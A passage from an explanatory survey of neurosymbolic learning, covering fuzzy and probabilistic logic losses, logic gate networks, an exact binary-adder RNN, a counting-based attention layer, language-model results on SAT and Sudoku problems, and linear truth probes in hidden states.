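The passes can miss conclusions that need reasoning by cases. From "if she smokes, she coughs" and "if she doesn't smoke, she coughs", it follows classically that she coughs. But if "smokes" has bounds of 0 and 1, so does "doesn't smoke", and neither rule raises the lower bound of "coughs" above 0.

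Training can penalise contradictions, meaning lower bounds that exceed upper bounds. On a small dataset about friends who smoke, the penalty removed every contradiction, partly by weakening the rules. The guaranteed degree of "smokers get cancer" fell to 0.57. Weakening the rules is reasonable if they are unreliable, but not if they must hold.

### Using probabilities instead

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the outputs as independent probabilities and penalises the network by

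loss = −ln(probability that the rule holds)

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate such probabilities by summing the probabilities of all true–false assignments in which the rule holds. Only "smokes but doesn't cough" violates the smoking rule, so the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.37. This equals 1 − a + ac, the last conditional in the first table.

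The two approaches diverge when a claim occurs more than once. Take "exactly one of x and y", with both outputs at 0.5:

- The probability is 0.5, however we write the rule.
- With product connectives, "(x or y) and not (x and y)" has degree 0.56, but "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" has degree 0.44.
- With Łukasiewicz connectives, the first formula has degree 1, so the loss is zero and training stops with two half-true outputs.

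Semantic loss reaches zero here only when one output is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Its slope is also zero when both outputs are 0.5, but any small difference between them then grows until they are crisp. Semantic loss is slower to calculate, though compiling the rule into a compact circuit beforehand often keeps the calculation manageable.

### When the rule must hold exactly

A high degree of truth does not guarantee that the final answers obey the rule. If "smokes" has degree 0.52 and "coughs" has degree 0.48, the Łukasiewicz conditional "if smokes, then coughs" has degree 0.96, but after rounding, the person smokes and doesn't cough.

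In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gap can be. They trained image classifiers with several logics and tested two rules. The first was that the correct digit keeps the highest score. The second was that, for photographs of dice, the network must report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. For each rule, an attack searched for small changes to a test image that would break it, and a verifier then tried to prove that no change within the same limits could. The table shows the percentage of images that passed, averaged over five runs.

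| Trained with | Digits: survived attack | Digits: proved | Dice: survived attack | Dice: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 2.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 5.9 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 3.4 |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 67.7 | 46.0 | 51.5 | 14.7 |

For the fuzzy networks on digits, the verifier left under 1% of cases undecided, so it found real violations that the attacks had missed for nearly every image. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the slope of a fuzzy loss vanishes once the rule is satisfied, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to search in. This also weakens training, which uses such attacks to find examples to learn from.

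Their own logic works with violations a and b that can be any real numbers, where lower means truer. Its "and" is a smooth version of the maximum:

a and b = (1/p) · ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

The slopes are the softmax weights of a and b at temperature 1/p, so the worse violation gets more of the gradient, but the other always gets some. The drawback is that "a and a" exceeds a by (ln 2)/p, about 0.14 for p = 5. Even the best method left most dice images without a proof. The proved rate of 46% had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs, and the networks were small.

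The alternative is to build the rule into the network's architecture. If the outputs are 0.9 for "smokes" and 0.3 for "coughs", we can replace the output for "coughs" with the larger of the two, which raises it to 0.9. "Coughs" can then never be lower than "smokes", so the rounded outputs obey the rule at any threshold, for every input and without training. According to *T-ILR* (2025), networks typically don't retain rules that appear only in the loss once training ends. Built-in methods need an explicit formula for the corrected outputs. They mostly use Gödel logic because researchers know such a formula for product logic only in special cases.

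Derkinderen and colleagues illustrate two ways to apply a logical rule with an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network can predict all three events and be penalized in training for inconsistent predictions. Another can predict only the burglary and the earthquake and compute the alarm from them. The second network always satisfies the rule, but if it misses a burglary and predicts no earthquake, it will wrongly predict no alarm.

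## Experiments with networks trained to make hard decisions

Networks trained with soft connectives often break their rules once we round their outputs. Researchers have therefore tried to train networks that make definite choices, such as one gate, one carry bit or one best candidate. A function that makes a definite choice has zero slope almost everywhere, so each method needs a smooth substitute for it during training.

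One common substitute is the straight-through gradient. The network makes a hard choice when it computes its output, but the training program uses the slope of a smooth function when it computes the gradient. The step neuron that gradient descent could not correct had an input of 1, a weight of 0.3 and a bias of −0.5. Its sum is −0.2, so it outputs 0 instead of 1. A sigmoid has a slope of about 0.25 there, so the program takes the slope of the squared error to be 2 · (0 − 1) · 0.25 = −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds about 0.05 to the weight. After five updates the weight is about 0.55, the neuron outputs 1 and training stops. The real error didn't change during the first four updates because its true slope was zero, but the substitute slope still moved the weight in the right direction. In a larger network, following such slopes may fail to reduce the loss.

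### Networks of logic gates

In a logic gate network, each neuron computes one of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced a trainable version in 2022. Each neuron reads two neurons in the previous layer and has a softmax weight for each of the sixteen functions. During training, it outputs the weighted average of their results, using x · y for "and" and similar formulas for the others. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight. To classify images, the network divides its last layer into one group of neurons per class and chooses the class whose group has the most ones.

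Keeping the largest weight can select the wrong gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron with weights of 0.4 for "A", 0.3 for "B" and 0.3 for "A or B".

| A, B | Output of the neuron | "A" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

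The outputs are closest to "A or B", but "A" has the largest weight. The two gates that return 1 in the second row together have 60% of the weight, though each has less than "A".

Rüttgers and colleagues instead learn four numbers per neuron, one for each row of its truth table, and round each of them to 0 or 1. This always gives the gate closest to the neuron's outputs. It also needs far fewer numbers for larger gates, such as 16 instead of 65,536 for a gate with four inputs.

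A second defect of the original version is that every gate competes with its own negation, so their contributions to the gradient tend to cancel. In a network with 40 layers, the gradient shrank to about 10⁻³⁴. With the four-number version alone, it still shrank to about 10⁻¹⁶, so Rüttgers and colleagues also start training with neurons that mostly copy one of their inputs.

### Shrinking the discretisation gap

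The discretisation gap is the change in a trained network's error when definite choices replace its soft ones. It arises because replacing each mixture with a single gate changes what the neuron computes, as in the example, and because the gates then receive zeros and ones instead of the intermediate values they received in training.

*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) studied the discretisation gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Discretisation lowered the accuracy of the usual logic gate network by about 3%. Nearly half of the network's neurons had not converged to a single gate, and their weights were about as spread out as before training.

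Their remedy adds random Gumbel noise to a neuron's sixteen scores at every training step and uses only the gate with the highest noisy score. With this type of noise, each gate's probability of being chosen equals its softmax weight. The neuron in the table would act as "A" in 40% of the steps, as "B" in 30% and as "A or B" in 30%. For the inputs 0 and 1 it would return 0 or 1 at random, but never 0.6. Later layers can't rely on such an unpredictable output, so training presumably pushes the neuron toward one gate. A hard choice has no useful slope, so the program computes the gradient from the soft mixture.

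This reduced the gap by 98% and left no neuron unsettled. Training reached the older method's accuracy 4.5 times faster. Noise alone helped, and adding the hard choice reduced the gap further but slowed learning slightly. The best test accuracy was still only about 58%, so a network can be almost perfectly crisp and still misclassify about four in ten photographs.

*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses two temperatures instead of one. A low temperature in the forward pass makes the choice of gate nearly definite, and a high temperature in the backward pass lets the gradient reach all sixteen gates. Networks trained this way used the gates more evenly than networks trained with the other methods tested.

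Another approach fixes gates during training, so that the rest of the network can adapt to them. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) compared several schedules on CIFAR-10. In one network, fixing all the gates at the end of training gave an accuracy of 64.6%. Fixing each gate once the gradient predicted that this would reduce the loss gave 66.3%, and fixing every gate at once, two thirds of the way through training, gave 66.4%. Fixing gates once their weights had settled gave only 64.1%. Gerlach concludes that exposing the network to discrete computation during training matters more than timing each choice carefully.

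### Confident gates and the best circuit

Gerlach proved in September 2026 that keeping only each neuron's highest-weighted gate is not always safe, even when every neuron puts nearly all its weight on that gate and no soft network does better than the original.

Suppose 1,000 neurons feed an output that adds up their values and divides the total by 10, and the right answer is always 1. Each neuron gives a weight of 0.99 to the gate that always returns 0, and 0.01 to the gate that always returns 1. Every neuron then outputs 0.01, so the total is 10 and the network's answer is 1. If we keep only the gate with the largest weight in each neuron, every neuron returns 0, and so does the network. The best circuit has ten neurons that return 1 and 990 that return 0. Any ten will do, so we can't tell from a neuron's own weights whether it should be one of them.

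In a network of 100,000 neurons, each neuron can have a weight of 0.9999 on the zero gate, and the discretised network is just as wrong. Rounding the rows of each truth table doesn't help, because 0.01 also rounds to 0. The general theorem covers the usual losses, including cross-entropy, but it proves only that such networks exist, not that training tends to produce them.

Gerlach's measurements suggest that confidence is a poor guide in trained networks too. Across the four convolutional layers of one network, the rank correlation between a neuron's uncertainty about its gate and the damage from fixing that gate was between 0.05 and 0.37. The prediction from the gradient did much better, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.99, but only when Gerlach applied it to the gate with the largest weight. Fixing that gate usually changes the neuron's output very little, and gradients are reliable for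 small changes. Choosing the gate with the best predicted effect from all sixteen tends to change the output a lot, and the prediction often fails for such large changes.

### A binary adder with two hidden neurons

Unlike classifying photographs, addition has a known exact rule for a network to find. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained a recurrent network to add two binary numbers from right to left. At each position, the network receives one bit of each number and must output one bit of the sum. It must also remember the carry, which is not included in the training data. The network has two hidden neurons with the activation function tanh, a version of the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. Including the output layer, it has only 16 weights and biases.

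Anselmi replaced the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing correct answers towards a probability of 1. In the new "dead-zone" loss, the penalty depends on the probability p of the correct bit:

- −ln p if p is below 0.90
- 0 if p is between 0.90 and 0.98
- −ln(1 − p + 10⁻⁷) if p is above 0.98

The last part pushes overconfident answers back down, which discourages very large weights. Once every answer is in the middle range, the loss has zero slope and the weights stop changing. This removes the pressure that, as György and colleagues reported, can spoil an exact solution.

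The training sets contained every sum of two four-bit numbers (256 sums), three-bit numbers (64) or two-bit numbers (16). The loss fell to zero after 8,717 passes through the data with 256 sums, but with 16 sums it took 302,834 passes and a modified optimiser that sometimes adjusted one weight at a time.

The sudden fall of the loss to zero, which Anselmi describes as a phase transition to Boolean logic, could come from a jump in the loss function itself. The penalty drops from 0.105 to 0 at p = 0.90. The 16 sums have about 44 output bits, so a single bit just short of 0.90 makes the average loss about 0.0024, which is the value recorded immediately before the fall. The last step may therefore have been one bit crossing the threshold, with hardly any change in the network.

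The trained networks passed tests on all sums of numbers up to 14 bits, 100,000 random sums of 250 bits, and difficult cases up to a million bits. Anselmi lists seven such networks, five trained on 256 sums and one on each of two smaller sets. The paper doesn't report how many runs failed or compare these runs with ones that used cross-entropy. Its claim that a suitably optimised network "inevitably" reaches such a solution therefore lacks support.

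### Why the adder works at every length

The proof covers a tidied version of one trained network. Anselmi rounded its weights and changed one of them slightly so that a single number Z, a weighted sum of the two hidden neurons' outputs, contains everything the network remembers. If S is the number of ones among the two input bits, the network computes

- h₁ = tanh(S/4 + Z − 0.7)
- h₂ = tanh(3.5 − 9S/4 − 35Z/4)
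- new Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂

and outputs 1 if 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive.

To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, we start at Z = 0. The rightmost bits are both 1, so S = 2. The output is 0 and Z rises to 0.269. At the next position, S = 1, the output is again 0, and Z becomes 0.272. A final pair of zeros gives the output 1 and lowers Z to −0.040. The outputs, written from right to left, form 100, which is 4.

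Z behaves like a carry bit because its value always falls in one of two intervals. Values from −0.058 to 0.015 mean no carry, and values from 0.21 to 0.283 mean a carry of 1. The table shows which intervals Z can move to from each one.

| Carry | Ones in the input | Range of the new Z | New carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.012 to 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.049 to −0.038 | 0 | 1 |
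| 0 | 2 | 0.215 to 0.276 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.051 to −0.035 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.226 to 0.277 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.216 to 0.244 | 1 | 1 |

These are the six rules of binary addition. Every range lies strictly inside the interval for its new carry, so the same table applies at every later position, and the network adds numbers of any length without error. The smallest margin is about 0.005, far more than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Because of this margin, the proof also holds after any sufficiently small change to the weights. The hand-built automata rely on the same principle, but here Anselmi tidied weights that came from training. The original trained weights have passed the tests but have not been proved correct.

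Another of Anselmi's examples, a hand-designed adder with three hidden neurons, shows why tests are not enough. The adder marks a carry of 1 by a positive value h. At each position where exactly one of the two input bits is 1, it replaces h with tanh(h), which is positive but slightly smaller. With a simple output layer, the adder works only while h stays above about 0.038. By the formula for tanh, h falls below that after roughly 1,000 such positions in a row, so the adder would pass every test on 500-bit numbers and fail on some longer ones. Anselmi repaired it by changing a few weights so that h settles at a value well away from 0.

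Anselmi also conjectures that recurrent networks can carry out any exact discrete algorithm in this error-proof way, and that suitable gradient descent can find the weights. The first claim can't hold for algorithms that need unlimited memory. The hidden values lie in a bounded space, which has room for only finitely many regions separated by a fixed gap, so the network is a finite automaton and can't multiply numbers of arbitrary length. Anselmi's multiplier stores the running total outside the network, and its trained part only has to copy the current input bit and always output the shift command.

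The second half doesn't follow from the proof either. The exact solutions fill a region of weight space instead of being isolated points, but the region may be small, and training may never reach it.

### Three failures of soft attention

The adder reads its input in a fixed order and needs to store one bit, whereas attention has to find the relevant facts among many. Mohsenvand distinguishes three ways this search fails as inputs grow.

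| Failure | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | The weight spreads over more and more candidates | Keep only the best candidates and count them |
| Resolution | Small errors in learned scores put close candidates in the wrong order | Compare the input values directly inside the layer |
| Carried error | A continuous state drifts when a network applies the same layer repeatedly | Rebuild the state each time from the input and a set of bits |

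A temperature of zero removes dispersion, but it can't correct inaccurate scores or stop a state from drifting.

Error carried from one pass to the next is easiest to see in a route-finding task. Mohsenvand gave trained networks a map of 250 towns, the farthest 63 roads from the start, and had them identify the town just before each one on its shortest route. The training examples had needed at most 15 roads. Three networks that carried a continuous state between passes got 58, 27 and 137 towns right, and their states were still changing after 80 passes. Three others that rebuilt their state from bits got all 250 right and stopped changing after about 71 passes. In these three, a fixed rule added up the route lengths, so the networks did not have to learn that arithmetic.

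Mohsenvand's "cold attention" layer combines the three remedies. It keeps a separate state for every pair of items. To work out how Ann is related to Carl, it goes through each of the other people, applies one learned yes-or-no test to Ann and that person and another to that person and Carl, and counts the people for whom both answers are yes. It then computes a second count in the same way with different tests. Both counts are whole numbers, however many people there are. The layer outputs only two bits, which record whether the first count is larger and whether the two are equal.

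The tests make hard decisions from the first training step and learn through straight-through gradients, using only final answers. The starting weights matter because if everyone initially passes every test, all the counts are equal, the bits never vary and training can't start.

### Results on larger problems

Maximum retrieval is the task of finding the item with the highest priority. The cold network counts how many other items outrank each item and picks the one with a count of zero. Mohsenvand trained ten such networks on at most 16 items and tested them on up to 16,384. Every network scored at least 99.95% at every size, and they erred only when the two highest priorities were equal in the computer's number format. The soft-count network described earlier had learned equally good comparisons and failed on large sets only because it counted them too softly.

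The cold network doesn't have to learn to compare priorities, because the layer does that itself. Its test receives only the result of that comparison and the two items' class labels. With ten classes there are at most 200 cases, and a network that handles all of them correctly works for sets of any size.

A harder test was 2-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which every condition has the form "x or y", where either variable may be negated. Each condition gives two implications, "if not x, then y" and "if not y, then x". The conditions are contradictory exactly when, for some x, a chain of implications leads from x to "not x" and another leads back. Each pass through the layer can join two chains into one, so ten passes can cover a chain of about 1,000 steps.

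Mohsenvand trained three networks on problems with at most 16 variables, giving them only yes-or-no answers. On problems with 500 variables, the three networks made one mistake in total. The longest contradictions in those problems took 256 to 511 implications, and the networks needed only 10 to 12 passes. An earlier network, trained with more passes than necessary and a higher learning rate, learned a rule that reached only about 24 to 31 steps.

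A parity equation states, for example, that an odd number of x, y and z are true. Mohsenvand proves that no network of this type, whatever its weights, can decide whether a system of parity equations has a solution if it isn't given the items' positions. It uses only the information that pairs of items provide through a third, and that information is identical for some solvable and unsolvable systems. Networks with random weights gave exactly the same answer at every pass for a solvable and an unsolvable system matched in this way. Gaussian elimination solves these systems easily, so the limit comes from the architecture.

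In an experiment on family relations, Mohsenvand attached the layer to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, without changing the model's weights. The model read sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the layer determined who was whose ancestor. After training on at most 16 statements, six networks answered every test question correctly with up to 1,000 statements. The language model alone performed at chance with 64 or more statements.

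Each trained layer is a finite table, so a computer can also prove that a network answers correctly at every problem size by checking two conditions. All 23 networks that had learned the task, across three language models, passed this check, and the proof checker Lean confirmed nine of the proofs. The five networks that had not learned the task all failed the check. One of them had answered 3,000 random problems correctly when allowed unlimited passes, but it needed more passes than it was meant to use.

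The guarantee assumes that the language model reads each sentence correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor. The first assumption failed on CLUTRR, a collection of family stories written by people. The model reported a relation for 31% of the pairs of people for whom the story gave none. The layer treated these errors as certain facts and derived more errors from them, so only 34.6% of its answers were right, against 33.3% for the language model alone. Accuracy rose to 56.5% when each fact kept the model's confidence in it. With the correct relations supplied, the layer answered 1,039 of 1,048 questions correctly, which suggests that most of its errors came from the facts it received.

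The layer also requires a lot of computation. For every pair of items, it checks every possible third item, so the work per pass grows with the cube of the number of items, while the work in ordinary attention grows with the square. With 1,000 items, each count takes a billion checks. Some tasks, such as depth-first search, also need more passes as the input grows.

### How much had to be learned

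The networks differ in when their decisions become hard and in how far we can trust the result.

| | Logic gate networks | Adder | Cold attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 3 million gates | 16 weights and biases | About 130,000 weights and biases in the standard version |
| Hard decisions | During or after training | Only at the output | From the first training step |
| Strongest result | 58% on photographs, with almost no gap | Proof for tidied weights | Proofs for 23 trained networks |

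The logic gate figures come from Yousefi and colleagues' network, which is by far the largest of the three. It has the crispest parts but is the only one without an exact result. Making decisions hard removes the difference between the trained network and the final one, but the decisions can still be wrong.

The exact results all come from small rules that the network applies many times. Addition has six rules, and all of them occur even in the 16 sums of two-bit numbers. The network handles a million bits because its design repeats the same step at every position, just as cold attention applies the same tests to every pair. The researchers built in this repetition, so gradient descent only had to find the rule. None of these experiments shows that gradient descent can find thousands of different rules exactly.

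Even a small rule is hard to learn if the examples omit some of its cases. In one of Mohsenvand's tasks, a network must divide a graph into groups of nodes that can all reach one another, and name each group after a particular node. The network confused nodes when several connections led into a group, which rarely happens in small graphs. Adding training graphs on which three trained networks disagreed raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1%. The remaining errors almost never appeared in graphs of 16 nodes, the largest size used in training.

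## Language models in use: logic problems, truth judgements and paradoxes

A general-purpose language model has to work out from a text which rules apply and how often to apply them, unlike a trained adder or a cold-attention layer. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most leading models, so researchers test these models on generated problems, which a program can make as large as needed and solve exactly.

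### Scores on harder puzzles

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) shows how quickly such scores go out of date. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each tried 200 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudokus, and solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50, writing about 51,000 tokens per puzzle. On 14 of the 23 it failed, it reached the output limit without answering. GPT-6.1 Sol gave no answer on 11 puzzles because of technical errors, and on 12 others it returned a grid that broke the rule for a row, column or box, a mistake anyone can find by looking at the grid.

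A puzzle's difficulty label can be a poor guide to whether a model will solve it. *SAT-RL* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.0% on easy puzzles, 72.3% on medium ones and 73.2% on hard ones in Enigmata, a collection of puzzles in seven categories. Its scores varied far more by category, with 100% on arithmetic puzzles and 52% on sequential ones. Training with a satisfiability solver raised the overall score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 33.9% to 59.9%, but the trained model still scored lower on hard puzzles (50.1%) than on easy ones (66.6%).

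Satisfiability problems allow finer control because we can increase the number of variables one at a time. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5 from 2025, on 3-SAT, where every condition joins three variables or their negations with "or". They paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one made by a single edit, such as negating one variable in one condition. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both formulas correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" would earn no credit even though it is right for half the formulas.

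If a model is right on a fraction r of the satisfiable formulas and a fraction u of the unsatisfiable ones, then

max(0, r + u − 1) ≤ fraction of pairs right ≤ min(r, u)

The two limits are the Łukasiewicz "and" and the min "and". With r = 1 and u = 0.6, ordinary accuracy is 80%, but the pair score is 60%.

GPT-5 judged 79% of pairs correctly at 25 variables and 35% at 50, although only about a fifth of the runs at 50 variables finished. Most models without reasoning training judged fewer than 20% of pairs correctly at 25 variables, while their ordinary accuracy stayed near 50%. They strongly favoured the answer "satisfiable", even for random formulas with so many conditions that almost none can be satisfied. On 2-SAT, which has a fast exact method, GPT-5 remained strong up to 50 variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't explain its decline on 3-SAT.

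### Gradual or abrupt decline

The pair scores fell smoothly as the formulas grew, but other tests found both gradual declines and collapses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on proof problems of increasing size. Gemini 3.1's scores fell very slightly and stayed nearly perfect on the longer problems. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 also declined slowly, though from lower scores. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro collapsed, scoring below 40% on the longest problems. The newer models mostly moved the point of failure to larger problems. All of these models are older than those in the October Sudoku test.

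Accuracy can fall steeply without a sudden breakdown in a model's reasoning, because small error rates compound over many conditions as they do over many written steps. Under the simple approximation in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that satisfies each condition with probability 0.99 gets the whole assignment right 82% of the time at 20 conditions, 37% at 100 and 5% at 300. The typical errors on larger problems are consistent with this, as models left variables without values, overlooked conditions or contradicted themselves. A limit on output, by contrast, does cause a sudden drop, because a model that runs out of tokens scores nothing.

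Older results show how much written reasoning helped as problems got longer. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a model is given equalities between variables and must decide whether two particular variables are equal. Without a reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 broke down when the answer needed more than one link. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, had an error rate below 1% that rose slowly as the chains got longer. Irrelevant clues can also reduce accuracy. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), adding five of them to grid puzzles of size 4 by 5 lowered o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

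*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) found that problems that take an exact solver longer to search are not always harder for language models. It used two families of unsatisfiable formulas that look alike but differ in how long their proofs must be. At the largest size, a standard solver ran into 51 times as many conflicts on one family as on the other. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did better on the family that was easy for the solver, by 20 and 17 points, but Llama 4 did worse on it by 32 points. None of the three is a reasoning model, so the result may not hold for models that carry out a search in writing.

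### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers can examine the hidden states of models with public weights. A linear probe is a single neuron trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by the hidden state that the model produces while reading them:

score = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the hidden state at one layer, usually at the statement's last token. Training adjusts the probe's weights, which define a "truth direction", but leaves the model unchanged.

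In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained such probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe scored nearly all true sentences as false and nearly all false ones as true in layers 4 to 10. This would happen if the early layers recorded only whether the city and the country belong together, because in a true negated sentence they don't. From the middle layers on, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

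It also handled "and", at least for two facts about cities, but it did badly on counting sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities ranked a true sentence of this kind above a false one only 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. A probe trained on the five-city sentences themselves did so 82% of the time. The hidden state therefore contained information about whether these sentences were true, but not along the direction that worked for simpler ones.

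The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction became almost perpendicular to the original one. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks, which explains why a probe trained on one task tends to fail on another. These models don't seem to have a single internal quantity that gives the truth value of any text they read.

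### A third state for unknown statements

A probe with two classes labels every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, "neither", for statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They used 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

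The method trains one probe for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", then combines the three scores with softmax. It uses every token instead of only the last, since the information may appear as soon as the country's name does. It recognised all three classes and transferred between subjects better than the alternatives. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false.

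Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models represent truth and falsehood as related signals but not as opposites. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the "true" and "false" directions would point in exactly opposite ways, and a measure of how many independent directions the pair spans would equal 1. That measure, which can be at most 2, averaged 1.93.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third class, "neither", covers statements the model has no information about, such as those about Staakess. This differs from the third value that some logicians give the liar sentence, because the liar's problem remains even for someone who knows every fact. The "neither" probe may also respond partly to unfamiliar names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want further checks on whether invented entities are a good substitute for facts a model doesn't know.

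### What a probe's score can show

A probe ends in a sigmoid, so its score lies between 0 and 1 whatever the model does. If the weighted sum is 0.4, the score is 0.60. Multiplying all the probe's weights by ten raises the score to 0.98 without changing which statements count as true. We therefore can't infer from a score of 0.60 that the model treats the statement as partly true, or from 0.98 that the model gives it a nearly crisp truth value.

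A score of 0.5 is just as hard to interpret because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, the model may be unsure or the probe may be unable to separate the two classes at that layer. Even if we calibrate the scores, so that 70% of the statements scored 0.7 are true, they describe how well we can predict the labels, not how true any statement is.

Changing the hidden state gives stronger evidence than reading it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted it along the "true" direction just before the model named, for example, a country. This changed the probability of the correct name more than that of a random one, so the direction influences the output. The average effect over many statements grew with the size of the shift. That average would grow gradually even if the effect switched on abruptly at a different threshold for each statement, so the result fits both crisp and graded values inside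 the model.

### Consistency between answers

If someone's beliefs obey the laws of probability and they give a sentence probability 0.7, they must give its negation 0.3. Many truth probes build this rule in by putting truth and falsehood on one line, so they can't test whether the model obeys it. Using separate directions for truth and falsehood removes this constraint and allows a model to have little support for both "Staakess is in Marbate" and its negation, which is sensible if support means evidence rather than probability. But this result concerns hidden states and doesn't tell us whether the confidence that models state in words for a sentence and its negation adds up to 1.

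A model that reasons logically should also give the same answer to two equivalent versions of a problem. Zhang, Chen and Chen translated their formulas into a graph problem called vertex cover, which is to decide whether a given number of points can touch every line in a graph. The translation preserves the answer, and most models gave matching answers in more than 80% of cases. When the answers differed, the one for the original formula was more often correct. High agreement can be misleading, however, because a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%.

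Verma made much smaller changes to five formulas, each stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing, which is impossible. Renaming the variables and shuffling the order produced 15 versions of each formula. Every proof of an original carries over step by step to its new versions. Llama 3.3 judged all five originals correctly but only 6.7% of the new versions, so its perfect score had depended on how the formulas were written.

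Models should also be able to justify their answers. If a model answers "satisfiable", we can ask it for an assignment and check it against each condition. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) scores this assignment separately from the verdict, because a model can score well on verdicts by answering "satisfiable" too often. The answer "unsatisfiable" is harder to justify because it needs a proof that no assignment works. For the pigeonhole formulas, the length of a resolution proof, the standard type, grows exponentially with n.

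### Self-referential sentences

Thrush and colleagues built *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024) to test whether language models understand self-referential sentences. Each example has two sentences that begin alike and end differently, one true and one false. "This sentence has five words" and "This sentence has nine words" would be one pair. In one task the model chooses or writes the ending, and in the other it judges whether a complete sentence is true. Control examples make similar claims about other pieces of text.

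All the models tested in January 2024 scored close to chance on both tasks. They also failed on the controls, so self-reference can't have been the only obstacle. They had trouble with statements about words and sentences in general. These scores are out of date, since every model tested is several generations old.

The dataset also contains no paradoxes. We can find the truth value of each sentence by counting or reading, whereas the liar has no correct answer of "true" or "false" to score against. We therefore can't use the dataset to learn whether a model would call the liar half true, reject the question or alternate between answers. We can't learn this from the mathematics of degrees of truth either, because it only shows which values are consistent.

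A controlled test of paradoxes would need problems whose answers a model can't recall from textbooks, and loops of sentences provide them. Suppose each sentence in a loop calls the next one true or false, and the last does the same for the first. The loop has no consistent classical assignment if the number of "false" claims is odd, like the liar, and exactly two if the number is even, like the truth-teller. A program can generate such loops, with their answers, at any length.

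### Handing the logic to a solver

A language model can translate a problem into a formal language and leave the deduction to an exact program. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) did this for zebra puzzles, which give clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the doctor" and ask which properties go with which house. With 4 houses and 5 properties, each property can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24⁵, or about 8 million, possible solutions.

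The model turns each clue into a command for a solver. The solver treats the puzzle as an exact cover problem, in which it chooses sets from a list so that every required item appears exactly once. The items include every combination of a house and a property, so each house gets exactly one pet, for example. If the solver finds no solution, the model receives feedback that its translation was too strict. If it finds several, the feedback is that the translation was too loose. If it finds exactly one, the program accepts it.

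The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by Qwen3 4B, a small open model that could write at most 4,096 tokens per call.

| Possible solutions | Model alone | With solver and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 98% | 97% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 71% | 97% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 7% | 83% |
| 10 billion to 10¹⁸ | 0% | 52% |

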